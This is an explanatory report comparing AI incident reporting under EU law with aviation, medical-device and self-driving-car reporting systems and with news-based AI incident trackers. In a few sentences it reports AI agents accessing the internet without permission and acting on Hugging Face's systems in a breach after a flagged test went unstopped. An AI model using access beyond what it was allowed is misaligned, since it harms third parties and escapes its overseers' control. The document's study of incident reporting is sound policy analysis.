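A researcher outside these institutions could not link the reports, because the European Supervisory Authorities publish DORA data only as anonymised totals, without bank names or the dates of individual incidents.

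The task changes if the bank bought its model. Suppose a software company sells the same model to 30 banks in three countries and sends all of them the faulty update. Up to 30 banks could file DORA reports, while the software company, as the provider, would report under the AI Act. Each DORA report would have to name the software company, so supervisors could recognise that the incidents had the same cause. They would then have unusually valuable data on how one AI fault affected banks that may have tested and supervised the model with different degrees of care.

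### The plan for a single portal

Many companies already report the same incident several times. A presentation in the Council of the EU's documents cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, an online portal where companies would submit reports under several laws. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed parts of the AI Act. ENISA would run the portal, which would forward each report to the right national authorities. The law firm Kennedys writes in its summary, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, that the triggers, contents and deadlines of NIS2 reports would stay the same.

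The portal could solve much of the linkage problem for ordinary technology failures. If the bank in the example submitted its DORA and data protection reports together, the portal could give both the same identifier. But Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws as part of the plan, and the AI Act is not among them, so the bank would still send its AI Act report separately. In its position paper *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to include the AI Act.

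Several national governments have since turned against a central portal. They objected that it would be complex and could endanger the security of information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The security objection has some force, because a database of recent incidents at banks, hospitals and power companies, perhaps including unfixed weaknesses, would be an obvious target for spies and criminals.

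The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would replace the central portal with one entry point in each country and an information point at EU level (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The Council also wants more uniform rules for notifications, including cross-border ones (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by late October.

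National entry points would help with the bank's case, since all its reports would start in one country. They would help less with the software company's faulty update, which would leave records in three countries. Those countries would need to use the same identifiers and be willing to exchange reports, and the information point would not necessarily ensure either.

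## Why is aviation safety data useful, and which of its conditions does AI lack?

The phrase "aviation-style database" runs together four sources of data. Different people produce them, and they answer different questions.

| Source | Who produces it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary confidential reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Finding hazards before anyone is hurt | Nobody verifies most of the accounts |
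| Compulsory occurrence reports | Aviation workers and their employers | Finding patterns across airlines and countries | Quality and completeness vary |
| Flight recorders | The aircraft, automatically | Establishing what the aircraft did | They rarely explain why people acted as they did |
| Accident investigations | An independent public body | Finding the causes of one accident | Few cases, and long delays |

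The aviation industry would learn slowly from accidents alone. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts only 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025, which killed 453 people. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that such accidents are too rare to give timely feedback on new equipment.

Aviation accidents are hard to learn from. According to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, accident investigators often have to reason backwards from incomplete facts, and surviving crew members may be afraid to admit a mistake. Minor incidents happen far more often, and the crew survives to describe them.

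### How NASA collects confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators learned another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

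The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not receive the reports because it also punishes pilots. NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences, agreed to collect them instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

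Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high can avoid a fine or licence suspension by reporting the mistake to NASA within 10 days. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The protection applies only to inadvertent violations, and it does not cover crimes, accidents, a lack of competence, or pilots with another violation on record in the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report in enforcement, but it can act if it learns of the mistake from another source.

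Two analysts read each report within five working days. They are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, code the most useful reports using a standard taxonomy, and sometimes telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original.

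Analysts can match reports and ask questions only while they still know who wrote them. Once that information is removed, a researcher usually cannot connect a record with the recorder data from that flight.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that marks closed pavement. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

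NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. But fewer than 20% enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and Flight Safety Foundation has noted that analysts choose them subjectively. Anyone can search and download the public records, which include the reporters' own descriptions of what happened.

### Why the counts do not measure safety

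The FAA warns that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some workers have never heard of the system, and others report mainly to avoid a penalty. NASA does not verify the reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorder's measurements.

A change in the number of reports can have more than one explanation. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to fewer flights during the pandemic. They rose to 106,087 in 2023, and AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA considered the increase a good sign. Both interpretations are reasonable, but more reports could also mean more danger. When reports to a smaller American programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, ACSF's *ASAP Mid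 Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that flying might have become safer or that fewer people might be reporting.

Airlines know how many hours they fly, but dividing the number of incident reports by flight hours corrects only for the amount of traffic. The share of incidents that people report is still unknown. NASA once tried to avoid this problem by surveying pilots about events they had experienced. The National Academies found deficiencies in the project and recommended against using its public data to estimate rates or trends.

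Aviation has reliable rates for accidents, which are difficult to hide, but not for everyday errors. An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would not show whether AI systems were becoming safer.

Incident reporting could still help make AI systems safer. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

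### What European law adds

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers and ground staff to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence, and their employer then has another 72 hours to send the report to the authorities. Each organisation must also have a voluntary reporting system for everything else.

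Under the aviation regulation, an "occurrence" includes an event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected. This covers near misses, which the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not. The aviation regulation also requires individual workers to report, while the AI Act places its duty on companies. A mechanic who finds a fault, for example, has to report it even if the airline doesn't want them to.

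Every record must include the date, place, type of event, a written account and a risk classification. If an aircraft is involved, the record must also include its model, serial number and phase of flight. Authorities use a common taxonomy and send their records to a central European repository within 30 days of entering them in their own databases. This lets a safety analyst in Portugal look for a fault that mechanics first noticed in Finland.

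The regulation also requires follow-up. An organisation whose analysis identifies a safety risk must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, the final results within three months. The authority then checks whether the organisation's response is adequate.

The regulation encourages honest reporting through "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience. Employers may not penalise workers for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

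Unlike reports to NASA's system, European reports can go straight to the aviation regulator, so protection for the people who file them depends on the regulator and the employer obeying limits on how they use the reports.

### What the official review found

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that reporting had grown faster than past trends and air traffic would predict. The central repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019.

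The Commission also estimated that the regulation had made reports about 10% more complete, but it measured how often people filled in the required fields, not whether the answers were right. The regulation allows "unknown" as an answer, so a completed field may contain no information.

The system's coverage remained uncertain. In the Commission's survey, 45 of 71 respondents thought the system collected all dangerous occurrences. National authorities were generally satisfied with the picture it gave them, but industry representatives said some occurrences went unreported. Many authorities stored voluntary and compulsory reports together, which made it hard to tell how many were voluntary.

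Reporters had less protection in practice than the rules required. Eleven countries had failed to appoint a body to enforce just culture, and only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew whether their country had one. In small organisations, colleagues could sometimes identify the people involved from the circumstances, even with names removed.

Authorities also complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. At the same industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they submitted it. The Commission thought that more reporting might have helped reduce accidents, but could not establish this with certainty.

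An AI regulator should expect similar problems. Aviation had compulsory reporting in Europe from 2003, a common vocabulary and a workforce used to filling in forms, but its data still needed years of repair.

### How three kinds of evidence explained the Boeing 737 crashes

In March 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but does not regulate airlines, could not determine why. Another 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132.

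The flight recorders recorded the aircraft's movements but not the position of its rudder, the hinged part of the tail that turns the nose left or right. The movements were consistent with a mechanical fault, but a pilot pressing the wrong pedal might also have caused them.

In June 1996 a third 737 rolled unexpectedly near Richmond, Virginia, but this time the crew regained control and landed. The captain could describe pressing the opposite pedal and finding it unusually stiff, and investigators had an intact aircraft to examine. Their laboratory tests on the rudder's hydraulic valve from the Pittsburgh crash showed that the valve could jam and that the rudder could then move opposite to the pilot's command.

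The NTSB compared simulations of such a reversal with the recorded movements and concluded in 1999 that a reversal was the most likely cause of the Pittsburgh crash. The captain's account could not have revealed the faulty valve. The tests showed only that the valve could fail, and the recordings alone fitted more than one explanation. Boeing redesigned the valve, and the FAA required airliners to record many more measurements.

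AI investigators can face the same ambiguity. The public information about EchoLeak fitted more than one cause, and an engineer's account or a rerun might have helped to choose between them.

### Which conditions does AI lack?

Regulators certify each aircraft design, and airlines fly the same models for decades, so a fault in one 737 is a reason to inspect all the others. An AI provider may replace its model within months, and the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools. But copies of a model version are identical, without the wear that makes one old aircraft differ from another. Investigators also cannot safely repeat a plane crash, but they can run a model again, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its test of Claude Mythos 5.

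Trained people witness most aviation incidents. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote 53% of the reports that NASA received in February 2026. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can see the error on an instrument. AI failures can be harder to notice, because a job applicant rejected by software cannot see how it treated other applicants, and AI agents may act when nobody is watching.

However, AI developers employ people in a position much like a pilot's. In late May 2026, well before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Under a rule like Europe's for aviation, the team might have had 72 hours to report it.

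Aviation measures exposure in flight hours, departures or passenger journeys. AI companies can count requests, but a request may produce anything from a single short reply to a thousand actions. Outsiders rarely see even those counts. Santoro's denominator problem therefore comes partly from secrecy, which regulators could reduce, and partly from the difficulty of choosing a meaningful unit.

Airliners must carry recorders that capture a specified list of measurements, whereas the AI Act lets providers decide what most logs contain and does not require logging for general-purpose models. The 737 case suggests that even a specified list will omit something important, so regulators need a way to add to it after each investigation.

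Europe has no neutral recipient for AI reports, because they go to the AI Office or national authorities, which also enforce the law. The AI Act has no equivalent of just culture. The FAA went six months without a report, which suggests that a voluntary AI reporting system run by an enforcement agency would struggle. NASA's incentive would also be hard to copy, because AI engineers have no licences to protect. They are more likely to worry about losing their jobs, so protection from their employers would matter more.

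Finally, airlines share a commercial interest in safety, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from its competitors too. Even so, before the 2014 regulation, some European governments withheld data from the central repository because they feared that others would use it to compare safety records, according to the European Commission. AI developers may have less reason to share data, because a rival's failure can bring them customers and a detailed account of their own failure could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

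### Should AI have its own version?

The best reason to distrust the analogy with aviation is that reporting alone did not make aviation safe. ASRS was added to an industry that already had certified aircraft, licensed pilots and independent investigators who could follow up on warnings. An AI database might collect thousands of unverified reports that nobody has the authority or evidence to investigate.

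Some AI failures are also unsuited to this kind of reporting. Discrimination in hiring may become visible only across hundreds of decisions, so no one witnesses an incident they could report. Deliberate misuse is also a poor fit. NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities with the names attached, and a public description of how someone manipulated an agent could help the next attacker.

Supporters can reply that AI does not need to copy all of aviation's system. The agent logs that Ezell and colleagues propose keeping would serve as something like a flight recorder. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, which supports having a confidential reporting channel separate from enforcement. GovAI complained that the voluntary investigations of 2026 were too narrow, which is an argument for giving investigators a legal right to evidence.

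Other industries have also adopted confidential reporting. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, and says that health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own. Firefighters do not work with a few certified designs or count anything like flight hours, so a reporting system can probably find hazards without those conditions. But the fact that these systems exist does not show that they work as well as ASRS.

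A confidential reporting channel seems most promising for staff at AI developers and at companies that run agents. It would be much less helpful to people affected by hiring or credit systems, where regulators need complete records of decisions.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates what such a channel might achieve. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop a test that a monitoring tool had flagged. If one of them had disagreed and filed a confidential report on Monday, 29 June, two analysts working at NASA's pace would have read it by about 7 July, two days before the agents first acted on Hugging Face's systems. An alert might have reached AI developers and hosting companies in time. If the same person had waited until the tenth day to file, the analysts might not have read the report until 14 July, after the breach.

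Confidentiality would have been harder to provide than in aviation, where a report about a wrong altitude could come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies run such tests, and only a few people were on call that night. To protect the reporter, the analysts might have had to remove the details that made the warning useful.

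## What have compulsory reports on medical AI and self-driving cars produced?

American companies have had to report failures of medical AI and self-driving cars for years. Researchers have used the crash reports to show that one company's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers do. The medical AI reports have exposed individual faults, but nobody can use them to work out how often a device fails.

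### How the FDA collects reports on medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must submit reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. This last category includes many near misses. Manufacturers have five days to report a problem that needs urgent action to protect the public, and 30 days otherwise.

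The FDA designed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. Each report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and has fields for the date, the location and the reporter's occupation. Reports also carry codes for the type of problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study from June 2026, sorted them into an international scheme with 27 main categories. AI systems share one of these categories with all other software, so a model that misreads a scan is grouped with an app that freezes.

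The database also does not mark which devices contain AI. The 2026 study searched for them by manufacturer and product name, while Babic and colleagues used a separate list that the FDA publishes.

### What 943 reports contained

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports, or little more than one per device on average over 14 years. Two products account for most of the reports. A machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, and a blood glucose monitor that works through a phone app had 275.

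The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its table contradicts this. The four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%), so four devices cannot account for more than that. The reports are still highly concentrated in a few product types.

These products may have more reports because they are more widely used or because their manufacturers report more diligently, rather than because they are unusually dangerous. Without knowing how often hospitals used each product, a researcher cannot tell which one fails more often. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

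Many reports also lacked basic facts.

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% or 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The second row has two figures because the paper gives 73%, but the counts beside it add up to 610 of 943 reports, which is 65%.)

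The gap in completeness between reports on AI devices and reports on other devices may have little to do with AI. The glucose monitor accounted for 29% of the AI reports, and its users are ordinary consumers. In one case, the manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to help investigate. A different mix of products might have led to more complete reports.

Some of the completed fields were misleading. The only two reports of a death involved the glucose monitor. In one, the manufacturer later established that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, the user's husband gave no indication that the device was involved. Another report recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient, who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A researcher who counted deaths and injuries by event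 type alone would have attributed all three to AI.

Better forms would fix only part of this problem. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The estimates are badly wrong, because about 80 patients should have had the disease. But an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients, so no single prediction is clearly a malfunction that a doctor could report. The same is true if a device gradually becomes less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

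Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also want independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. Investigating first would make the classifications more accurate, but the FDA would hear about dangerous devices later. It would be safer to require a quick report and correct it after the investigation.

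Other studies suggest the database misses problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in September 2025, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, so companies must have recalled some devices that had no reported event. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. That could mean AI devices are safer, or that doctors have more trouble noticing when they fail.

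The number of reports will probably rise because the number of devices is growing quickly. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of devices at over 1,247 by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018.

### Which car crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It lists the companies that must report, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

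The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. The driver-assistance systems it covers can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person has to watch the road throughout. For both, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
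|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, but the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

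The company must report a crash even if it has only heard an unverified allegation, for example from a customer or a newspaper. It does not have to decide first whether its software caused the crash, whereas a provider under the AI Act has to judge causation before reporting. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Such a broad trigger produces many reports about events in which the software was not at fault, such as another driver hitting a stationary robotaxi. The 2025 amendment removed many of these reports. Before it, companies had to report robotaxi crashes however slight the damage, and had only one day to report the most serious crashes. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports by different companies on the same crash.

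Because of these changes, crash totals from before and after them are not comparable. A crash in which another driver lightly bumped a stopped robotaxi would appear in the data if it happened in May 2025 but not if it happened in July, so a fall in the total that summer would not show that robotaxis had become safer. Researchers can still compare crashes in which an airbag deployed, because those were reportable throughout.

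NHTSA publishes the individual reports every month as downloadable files. It adds one identifier that links reports on the same crash and another that links crashes involving the same vehicle. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that these identifiers can be wrong when a company has entered a vehicle identification number incorrectly. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

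Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These fields probably matter most for finding a cause. If a company hides the version, outsiders cannot check whether crashes became more common after a software update.

In 2026 several commenters asked NHTSA to collect more data. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order unchanged and declined to add mileage, near misses or outside verification. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but researchers must rely on companies to volunteer the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA plans to turn the order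 into a permanent regulation and could add a mileage requirement then. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate planned rule that would identify ways to track the safety of automated driving.

### What researchers learned once Waymo published its mileage

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, combined this mileage with the crash reports Waymo had to send to NHTSA. It covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025.

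To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers divided the number of police-reported crashes by state estimates of miles driven. They matched the figures to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's data, so that they would not compare a city robotaxi with a lorry on a rural motorway. They then compared the rates for three outcomes that human crash records also cover: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death.

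Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag-deployment crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers, but some were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

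The study came from Waymo itself, as TechSpot points out, so an independent check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published one in July 2026. That study, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024.

Its researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records. They then removed about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 happened without a human driver.

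Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles, so 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

The largest uncertainty is the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. For its true rate to be that high, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded roughly 140 crashes, which seems unlikely. The comparison may even make Waymo look worse than it should, because people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, including many that a reasonable person would report.

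The comparison has other limits. Waymo's cars mostly used slower city streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, and carried no passengers for nearly half their miles, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. But the main finding has support that does not depend on Waymo's crash reports. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2024 study of third-party insurance claims also found substantial reductions.

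The IIHS study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, both robotaxi competitors of Waymo. Nobody can tell from these counts whether Cruise's cars were safer than Waymo's, because only Waymo shares its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires data on crashes but not on distance driven. This can suggest where the software is relatively weak, but not whether it is safe. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 40 crashes at intersections, 40 rear-end collisions and 20 other crashes, while robotaxis have 4, 20 and 16. Rear-end collisions make up 40% of the human drivers' crashes and 50% of the robotaxis', even though the robotaxis have half as many rear-end collisions.

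To give a meaningful incident rate, the miles counted also have to cover the same driving as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents from a public database by the miles that companies reported to California, and calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents included near misses and came from several places, not only California. The paper advises caution in comparing this rate with human drivers'.

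In the best of these studies, the full IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts and classified them by hand. They consider this unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. NHTSA expects about 5,400 new reports a year on automated driving. The IIHS wants the crash reports to use the same injury scales as other federal crash databases, which would remove some of this work.

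### Why the same order works less well for driver assistance

The same order covers driver-assistance systems, and NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports on them a year. But private owners drive most cars with these systems, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash. Some cars automatically send data to the manufacturer after a crash, while others record little about whether the system was on.

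A manufacturer that receives data from its cars can look more dangerous than an equally safe rival that relies on customer complaints.

Manufacturers do not have to report how far people drive with the system on. The cars' total mileage would be a poor substitute, because one driver might use the system every day and another never. Even with the right mileage, a comparison with unassisted driving would be unfair if people mainly used the system when driving was easy.

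NHTSA uses these reports to look for possible defects, and they have informed numerous investigations. A few similar crashes can be enough for such an investigation. The reports cannot show which manufacturer's system is safest, or whether driving with assistance is safer than driving without it.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath. It stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

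According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement of the case, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event on 3 October and later that day filed the required report, which left out the dragging. A second report on 11 October also left it out. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash.

NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both reports. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty. It also reviewed its other reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

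The first two reports would have passed any automatic check for blank fields or impossible dates. A researcher who relied on them would have recorded a collision that another driver started and a robotaxi tried to avoid, and would have missed the more serious failure, which was what the software did next. The evidence for that failure was in the video. A regulator that wants accurate reports therefore needs to compare at least some of them with recordings, police reports or witnesses' accounts.

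NHTSA compares reports with other sources, such as police reports and the news. In 2026 it rejected a requirement for outside verification, partly because this would delay the reports. But it could keep its deadlines and check a random sample of reports after they are filed. This would give researchers an estimate of how many reports leave out something important.

The settlement required Cruise to report every 90 days on the miles its cars drove in each postcode area, significant software updates and known traffic violations. NHTSA thereby obtained from one company the mileage needed to calculate incident rates and a history of software updates, neither of which its general order requires.

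The order requires companies to report only crashes, so it leaves out most conflicts like those examined in a separate NHTSA investigation of Cruise. According to NHTSA's closing summary, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, of which only five were collisions. The rest could have provided a lot of information about how the cars behaved around people. Cruise had shut down by the time the investigation closed.

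### Which of these conditions do the European rules supply?

The Waymo studies were possible because the records were public and provided a countable event and a denominator for calculating rates. Researchers could also identify whose technology was driving, though not always which version. The other collections lack at least one of these features.

| Condition | Medical AI | Waymo's robotaxis | Driver assistance | High-risk AI under Article 73 |
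|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable event | Only partly, since someone must judge the device's role | Yes, a crash | Yes, but manufacturers miss many | Only partly, since the provider must judge cause and harm |
| Denominator | No | Yes, voluntarily | No | Not required |
| Identifiable version | Product named, but changes to training data not tracked | Reported, but the company can ask to hide it | Reported, but the company can ask to hide it | Not specified in Article 73 |
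| Public reports | Yes | Yes, monthly | Yes, monthly | Not required |

Article 73 of the AI Act therefore looks more like the medical system than the crash reports. It will not collect most failures of medical devices or cars, and the hiring and education systems it does cover have no obvious equivalent of a crash. A regulator could choose an event to count, such as an automated rejection that an employer reverses after a complaint. This would miss applicants who never complain, but two companies would count reversals in the same way.

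The other European rules supply some of what is missing. The Code of Practice for the most capable models includes events that are fairly easy to count, such as the theft of a model's weights. DORA reports include the size of the affected service, which can serve as a denominator, but only for firms that had a major incident. Logs that follow the draft international standard should let an investigator find out which version was running even if the incident report leaves it out. None of the three gives researchers public access to individual reports, partly because of confidentiality rules.

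A denominator would probably be the easiest condition to add. A provider that logs each use of its hiring system can count the applications it scores, just as Waymo counts miles. The Commission can also ask the developers of general-purpose models for such figures without a new law. When it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents they had recorded, it could have asked in the same letter how many hours their agents had run.

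## What can AI incident trackers built from news reports show?

Trackers built from news reports do not depend on companies to report their own failures. They can show that a kind of failure has happened and often link to several accounts of it. But their totals depend as much on what journalists and editors choose to include as on how often AI systems fail.

### How the four main trackers work

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit sources, usually news articles, and anyone can do so. Work on the database began in late 2018, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors.

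An editor then decides whether the source describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and either harm or a credible near miss. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the source to it, so a later lawsuit or recall does not create a second incident. The editor also writes a short description and names who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Editors record public allegations and do not investigate every claim.

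A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It would probably count if a nurse overruled a triage system in time, but usually not if a robot detected its own fault and shut down. The latest version of the guide, from October 2026, also lets editors create separate entries for a disinformation campaign and a notable event within it, so anyone counting incidents has to check for overlaps.

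The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five main steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
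3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them belong with the new one.

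This description may be out of date, because the explanations attached to recent entries mention two further categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use". If the OECD has changed its categories, counts from before and after the change may not be comparable. The page also gives two figures for the monitor's output, about 10 entries a day and about 30. The total number of entries grew by roughly 4,400 between spring and mid-November 2026, or at least about 20 a day.

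AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. The repository covers broader issues as well as incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

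The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the AI Act. It collects no cases of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

| Tracker | What one entry covers | Who classifies it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
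| AI Incident Database | An event that did harm or nearly did | Human editors | Numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
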